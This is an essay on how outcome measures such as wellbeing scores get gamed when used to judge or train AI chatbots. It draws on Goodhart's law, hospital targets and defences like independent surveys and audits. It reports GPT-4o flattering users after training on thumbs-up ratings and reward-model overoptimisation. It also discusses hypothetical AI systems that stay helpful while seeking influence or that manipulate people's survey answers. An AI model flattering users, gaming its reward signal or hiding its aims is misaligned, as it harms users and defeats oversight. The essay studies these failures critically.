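When California publishes how often each companion chatbot refers users to a crisis service, parents, journalists and regulators will compare the operators. Each operator will then have a reason to care about how its number looks as well as how its users are doing. Any outcome indicator, including a loneliness score, would have the same effect once sales or fines depended on it.

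### Two laws from the 1970s

In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by controlling the amount of money in the economy. There are several ways to count money, and each country tended to choose the count that had tracked incomes, and therefore inflation, most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and incomes had broken down, often most severely for the counts the banks had chosen as targets. Goodhart's *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984) describes Britain's experience as "troublesome and at times unhappy".

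At a conference in Sydney in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a pattern seen in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control something. This is now called Goodhart's law. In a first-person account reproduced in *Goodhart’s law* (2018), he calls it a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited evidence. Some of the breakdown probably had other causes, such as the oil shock of 1973. Luck may also have played a part, because a bank that picks the steadiest of several relationships is likely to pick one that was steady partly by chance.

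The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its popular wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her version is stronger than his original, and some targets have worked.

The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar argument in the 1970s. He wrote that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it. The indicator also becomes more likely to "distort and corrupt" the activity it tracks. One of his examples was a school programme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught pupils the answers to questions on the final test, so the scores stopped measuring what pupils knew and pupils spent lessons memorising answers.

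### Four ways a measure can fail

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms that people often lump together.

*Regressional* failure happens even if everybody is honest. Suppose a regulator scores hundreds of AI products on how much they improve wellbeing, and that

*score = true benefit + noise.*

The noise might come from which users happened to answer the survey. Suppose that benefit and noise are independent, have an average of zero, follow bell-shaped distributions and vary equally between products. A product that scores 2 probably got there through a mixture of benefit and luck. Its expected benefit is

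2 × (variance of benefit) / (variance of benefit + variance of noise) = 2 × 1 / (1 + 1) = 1.

If the noise had three times the variance of the benefit, the expected benefit would be only 0.5. The regulator should still prefer the product with the higher score, but not expect it to help people as much as the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) treats this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because Bayes' theorem gives the correction. Manheim and Garrabrant call it unavoidable. Both can be right, because the correction removes the bias from the estimate but can't show which of the top products scored well by luck.

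*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows, however, that if extreme measurement errors are common enough compared with extreme benefits, a higher score can go with a lower true benefit among the top scorers. For example, a chatbot could top the ranking because the survey reached only its most devoted fans, whatever it did for everyone else.

*Extremal* failure happens when a measure moves outside the range in which it was informative. If one company receives 20 complaints per million users and another receives 200, the first probably treats its users better. But a company that receives none may have a broken complaint form. This kind of failure is harder to anticipate because data from ordinary companies contain no sign of it.

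*Causal* failure happens when someone changes a measure's value without changing what made it informative. For example, if users of the mental health chatbot Ash came back more often because they felt better, sending them daily reminders would increase use without improving their lives. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example from training. If informative answers tend to be long, a system that scores answers may learn to reward length, and a model trained on those scores will write longer answers that are no better.

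*Adversarial* failure happens when someone with other goals exploits the measure. Suppose a chatbot company must pay a fine if it gets more than 100 complaints per million users. It could offer a free month to anyone who withdraws a complaint. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a government reward for dead ones.

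### How to raise a wellbeing score without helping anyone

Imagine that every chatbot company has to publish its users' average life satisfaction. One company has 1,000 users, of whom 800 rate their lives at 7 out of 10 and 200 at 3. The average is

(800 × 7 + 200 × 3) / 1,000 = 6.2.

If half of the unhappy users leave, the average of the remaining 900 is

(800 × 7 + 100 × 3) / 900 ≈ 6.56.

The score has risen by about 0.22 SD, although nobody's life has changed. That is twice the improvement in loneliness among people who gave up AI for two weeks in the deactivation experiment. A company could raise its score this way by making its chatbot curt with people who want to talk about their troubles, or by advertising to people who are already happy. Similarly, Campbell described how staff at employment offices concentrated on the easiest cases when managers judged them by how many people they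 placed in jobs.

The company could also raise its score immediately by moving the survey from a random time to the end of a successful task. Someone who has just finished a job application with the chatbot's help may rate her life a 7, while at three in the morning she might have rated it a 5.

Complaints are even easier to reduce. The company could put the complaint form behind several screens so that most people give up before finishing it.

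None of this requires dishonest employees. A designer may move the survey to the end of a task because more people answer it there, and unhappy users leave many products on their own. These innocent explanations make gaming hard to prove, even when an outsider suspects it.

### Penalties for hospital readmissions

Hospitals provide better evidence than AI companies, because governments have judged them by outcome indicators for years. In October 2012, Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, began cutting payments to hospitals where unusually many patients were readmitted within 30 days. The maximum cut later reached 3%. Readmissions for the first three conditions covered (heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia) fell from 21.5% in 2007 to 17.8% in 2015.

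Christopher Ody and colleagues estimated that about half of the apparent improvement came from a change in how diagnoses were recorded. Medicare adjusts readmission rates for how ill each hospital's patients are. At about the time the programme began, it changed its electronic forms so that hospitals could record more diagnoses. This made patients look sicker on paper, which lowered the adjusted rates even without any cheating by hospitals.

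The dispute over deaths is more serious. The indicator counts a patient who dies at home as not readmitted, so a hospital that wrongly turned people away could improve its score. Rishi Wadhera and colleagues studied about eight million hospital stays and found that, after the penalties began, deaths within 30 days of discharge rose faster than the earlier trend for two of the three conditions. The additional rise was 0.25 percentage points for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia, mainly among patients who died without being readmitted.

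Other researchers doubt that the penalties killed anyone. Rohan Khera and colleagues found that deaths after discharge for heart failure were already rising before the programme and didn't rise faster once it began. Kumar Dharmarajan and colleagues found that hospitals with larger drops in readmissions had, if anything, slightly better trends in deaths. Wadhera's team also found no significant increase when it counted deaths within 45 days of admission. Counting from admission matters because sending dying patients home earlier moves deaths from the hospital to the weeks after discharge without adding any.

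The evidence does not establish that Medicare's penalties for hospital readmissions increased deaths, though a small increase remains possible. Researchers could investigate this only because Medicare also recorded deaths, which did not affect the penalties. If a government penalised AI companies for the number of users in crisis, it would similarly need to know what happened to people who stopped using the product.

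### A waiting-time target that seems to have saved lives

In 2004, England's health service required emergency departments to admit, transfer or discharge 98% of patients within four hours. Many departments met the target in ways that suggest gaming. Unusually many patients left in the last few minutes before the deadline, and doctors admitted some who might otherwise have gone home. For 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of patients had spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had. Some patients may have misremembered, but probably not enough to explain such a large gap.

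The target still seems to have helped patients. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye used the pile-up of departures just before four hours to estimate how long patients would otherwise have waited. They found that the target shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes and reduced their deaths over the following month by about 14%. These estimates depend on reconstructing what would have happened without the target, so they are less certain than those from a randomised trial. But they are good evidence that a target can benefit patients even when hospitals game it.

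One reason may be that delay itself endangers some emergency patients, so most honest ways of meeting the target also help them. An AI company has fewer honest ways to raise its users' life satisfaction, which depends mostly on their families, jobs and health. The company may be tempted to game the indicator because that is easier than making a real difference.

### How user ratings helped make GPT-4o flatter people

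Managers can set a measure as a target, but AI companies can go further and train a model directly on it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened when the company added users' ratings to GPT-4o's training.

OpenAI trains its models with reinforcement learning. The model writes replies to a prompt, the company scores them with several *reward signals*, and it adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. An update released on 24 and 25 April 2025 added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. The signal was reasonable because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer a reply that agrees with them. OpenAI believes that this signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The new version validated people's doubts,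 fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. The model did well on its standard tests, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured flattery. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. The company changed the model's hidden instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

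The A/B test was a poor check on the training because both used the same kind of evidence. Training had pushed the model towards replies that get a thumbs-up, and the test counted thumbs-up ratings, among other things. A model that had learned to please users at their own expense would pass. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), says that the company "focused too much on short-term feedback".

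This is a company's early explanation of its own mistake, and it gives no figures for how much ratings rose or how often the model flattered people. The update included several changes, so it is unclear how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't measure whether users were worse off.

A later trial offers some evidence that flattery can harm people. *Optimising for Flourishing* (Ruan, Teubner and Bremen, 2026) describes research by Ibrahim and colleagues, who assigned people to more or less flattering chatbots for three weeks. Those with the more flattering versions ended up less satisfied with their in-person social contact and were more likely to return to the chatbot. A company that judged the chatbots by repeat use alone would have rated the more flattering versions higher.

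### Why training on a measure presses harder than judging by it

If a regulator judges OpenAI by a wellbeing score, managers have to think of ways to raise it. Each idea takes time and money, and an employee may object or tell a journalist. If OpenAI uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the score, the training can test millions of replies and reinforce whatever scores well, including tricks that nobody at the company thought of or approved.

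Even in the simple model of benefit plus noise, selecting from more options increases both the benefit to people and the amount by which the score overstates it. If a company picks the best-scoring of 4 options, that option will score about 1.5 on average, of which 0.7 is benefit and the rest is noise. If training in effect picks the best of a million, the winner will score about 6.9, of which 3.4 is benefit. The score then overstates the benefit by 3.4 points instead of 0.7.

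More training can make a chatbot's replies worse. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, researchers used one AI model as a stand-in for human judges and trained a second to imitate its ratings. They then optimised a chatbot's replies to get high ratings from the second model. Both models' ratings rose at first, but after enough optimisation, the second model's ratings kept rising while the first model's fell.

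The setting was artificial, the models are now old, and the judge was not a person. More capable models may also manipulate the measure deliberately, which the models studied were too weak to do. The paper warns that its results might not hold once models have this ability.

Wellbeing has some protection from being optimized directly, because training can't wait six months for a life satisfaction survey after each reply. A company that wanted to train a chatbot on wellbeing would probably build a model to predict it from conversations, then train on the predictions, which would be a further proxy for how people's lives are going. Transcripts in which users say they feel better would score well, and the chatbot could get users to say so by flattering them.

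Judging a company by an indicator also gives it a reason to train on that indicator or on something close to it. A law that only requires companies to publish wellbeing scores could therefore influence how their models talk to people.

### Christiano's argument that measured outcomes could hide failure

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that this problem could grow to affect all of society. He starts by contrasting getting Bob to vote for Alice with helping Bob work out whether he should. Someone can win Bob's vote by trying many messages and keeping those that work. Trial and error doesn't work for helping him decide, because no quick measurement shows whether he has decided wisely.

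Christiano lists other such pairs, such as reducing reported crime and preventing crime, or improving someone's reported life satisfaction and helping them live a good life. People already find it easier to pursue the measurable goal in each pair, and machine learning widens the gap because it can search through enormous numbers of strategies. We would try to guide it by building proxies for what we care about, but Christiano expects these to match the real goals less well over time. Eventually, AI systems pursuing measurable goals could shape society more than people's own intentions do.

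Surveys might not reveal the problem. In the comments on the post, Christiano imagines people training AI to take actions that lead to videos they would rate as acceptable. He suggests that the videos will still look fine when things have gone badly wrong. A wellbeing survey could fail in the same way if AI had become very good at influencing people's answers. Christiano is describing what failure would look like, and he thinks it more likely that people will solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

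People can spot a bad measure when it produces absurd results, but gradual harm is easier to miss. The mathematician George Dantzig once had an early computer work out an ideal diet, and it recommended 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, it recommended 200 bouillon cubes a day, and he eventually settled for a common-sense diet. Dantzig could see the mistake before he ate anything. If a chatbot made people slightly lonelier each year, no absurd result would alert anyone, and users would be affected before anyone had reviewed the results.

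*Some thoughts on risks from narrow non agentic AI* objects that competition punishes organisations that chase crude measures. A company that maximises customer retention this month may lose those customers next year. This is a good objection when customers eventually notice the harm. The paper makes an exception for organisations whose success depends on politicians who look only at easily measured results. Judging AI companies by a published wellbeing score could put them in that position.

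Carl Shulman, in the discussion of Christiano's post, doubts that society would stay in such a half-failed state for long. He argues that if AI were fairly well aligned with what people want, they would use it to undo problems such as manipulation by websites that maximise clicks, and that if they had lost the power to do so, they would go on to lose nearly all control. Donald Hobson, commenting on *Clarifying “What failure looks like”* (Clarke, 2020), also suggests that the outcome could be extreme. An AI that reduces crime might start by improving education and cutting lead pollution, but he sees no sharp line between these and rewiring people's brains.

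The evidence so far supports part of Christiano's argument. In the GPT-4o episode, a measured result improved while the product got worse, but people noticed within days because the flattery was easy to spot. The slower harms he describes would be harder to notice, and a society that relied only on self-reports would be poorly prepared to detect them.

### Why good everyday outcomes don't rule out a catastrophe

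Even a perfectly honest wellbeing indicator has another limitation. Suppose an AI system makes a billion people happier but also has a 1% chance each year of causing a catastrophe. The chance that it gets through ten years without one is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90%.

A system with no risk would always get through ten years, so a decade of excellent results barely helps to distinguish it from a system with a small risk.

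Having more users doesn't solve this problem if the danger depends on conditions that haven't yet occurred. A billion ordinary conversations provide strong evidence about how a model behaves in such conversations, but little about what it would do if given control of a power grid. The second half of Christiano's post concerns AI systems that seek influence and could later come into conflict with people. Such a system might have good reason to be helpful until then, so its good outcomes would be weak evidence of its safety. Ruling out such failures requires other evidence, such as tests under unusual conditions and studies of how models work internally.

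### Defences against gaming, and what they cost

*Independent collection* makes it harder for a company to choose whom to ask and when. England's patient survey showed a gap that did not appear in the hospitals' own figures. For AI, a national statistics office could draw a random sample of accounts that were active at the start of the year and survey their users at random times, including those who had since stopped using the product. This would address both survey tricks in the example above, but it would cost money, require companies to hand over contact details, and miss people who refuse to answer.

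*Keeping a measure out of training* gives an independent check on the result. In the model of benefit plus noise, products that score 2 on one survey should average only 1 on a second survey with separate noise, as long as nobody used the second to choose them. The drawback is that the company can't use some of its best information about harm to improve the AI. It can still use the second survey to decide whether to withdraw a version. But if it tries 20 versions and releases the one that does best on the second survey, that survey is no longer an independent check.

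*Random audits* can work even if inspectors check only a few cases. The economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt estimated that teachers or administrators cheated on tests in at least 4% to 5% of Chicago's elementary school classrooms each year. In 2002, they helped the city retest more than 100 classrooms under supervision, including some chosen at random. Scores in the suspected classrooms fell by more than a year's worth of learning, while those in the others barely changed. Audits only deter companies if the penalty is large enough, however. If gaming a score earns a company $1 million and it has a 5% chance of getting caught, the fine has to exceed

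$1 million / 0.05 = $20 million.

Auditors of AI companies would also need access to private conversations or to the users themselves.

*Using several indicators* helps when the tricks that improve one make another worse. A chatbot that drives away unhappy users raises average life satisfaction but increases the number of people who leave. The deaths that researchers checked after the readmission penalties served the same purpose. But more indicators also give a company more results to choose from. If it measures six independent outcomes and the AI affects none of them, the chance that at least one shows a significant change at the 5% level is

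1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26%.

*Fixing the analysis in advance* prevents the company from choosing the analysis that looks best. The company would publish which outcomes it will measure, how it will treat people who drop out, and what result would count as harm. Nobody can plan for a harm they haven't thought of, so researchers should be free to report surprises, as long as they make clear that these were not part of the plan.

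These defences work best together. An independent survey can still give misleading results if the company trains its AI on the questions, and a published plan helps little if the company controls who answers.

### Proposals to govern AI by human flourishing

Two papers from 2026 propose making human flourishing the main test of whether AI succeeds. Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that people's choices may become a worse guide to their wellbeing as AI gets better at persuading them, because an AI can satisfy wants that it helped create. She would therefore judge AI by its lasting effect on people's ability to live well, and treat prices and profits as partial evidence.

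Ruan and colleagues propose a way to measure this. Their Flourishing Metrics cover physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary wellbeing. They combine surveys with data such as sickness absence and participation in community groups. They then define

*Return on Flourishing = change in flourishing / resources invested.*

In a hypothetical example, a company introduces AI that changes 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case. Under the proposal, the company would have to redesign the system before extending it, because gains in one area can't cancel serious losses in another.

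The proposal includes some defences against gaming but works against an important one:

| Defence | What Ruan and colleagues propose |
|---|---|
| Independent collection | Independent validation and assurance, though companies would run the first pilots |
| Keeping the measure out of training | Adding flourishing to what AI systems optimise |
| Random audits | No specific scheme |
| Several indicators | Six kinds of wellbeing, with a minimum for each and protection for each affected group |
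| Analysis fixed in advance | Minimums agreed beforehand, and checks that results hold under other weights and methods |

The minimums are the best part, because a company couldn't make up for lonelier workers by paying them more, and outsiders would help to set the limits. A pilot would still have to keep surveying workers who lost their jobs. Otherwise, dismissing the unhappiest workers would improve the score.

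The formula itself has weaknesses. Its expanded form subtracts flourishing before the AI from flourishing afterwards, which could let a company take credit for an economic recovery. Ruan and colleagues also require a comparison with what would have happened otherwise, and only that comparison prevents this error. Because the formula is a ratio, it can also favour trivial projects. A project that costs $1,000 and improves flourishing by 0.01 points has twice the return of one that costs $1 million and improves it by 5 points.

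The proposal is least convincing where it treats flourishing as something for AI to maximise. Ruan and colleagues suggest training AI on

*R = αΠ + βF,*

where Π is profit, engagement or output, F is flourishing, and α and β are weights. They expect β to approach 1 as AI makes goods abundant. This would put on F the kind of pressure that user ratings came under in the GPT-4o update. Because surveys are slow, they also want quicker indicators from existing data, and these are easier to misread. They acknowledge, for example, that greater use of mental health services can mean either that more people are distressed or that more people are getting help.

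Ruan and colleagues recognise much of this danger. They state that Return on Flourishing is not a "ready-made universal reward function", that nobody has yet tested it in a field trial, and that maximising it should not override people's rights. But if a company trained on F, it would need a separate measure of flourishing to find out whether people were better off.
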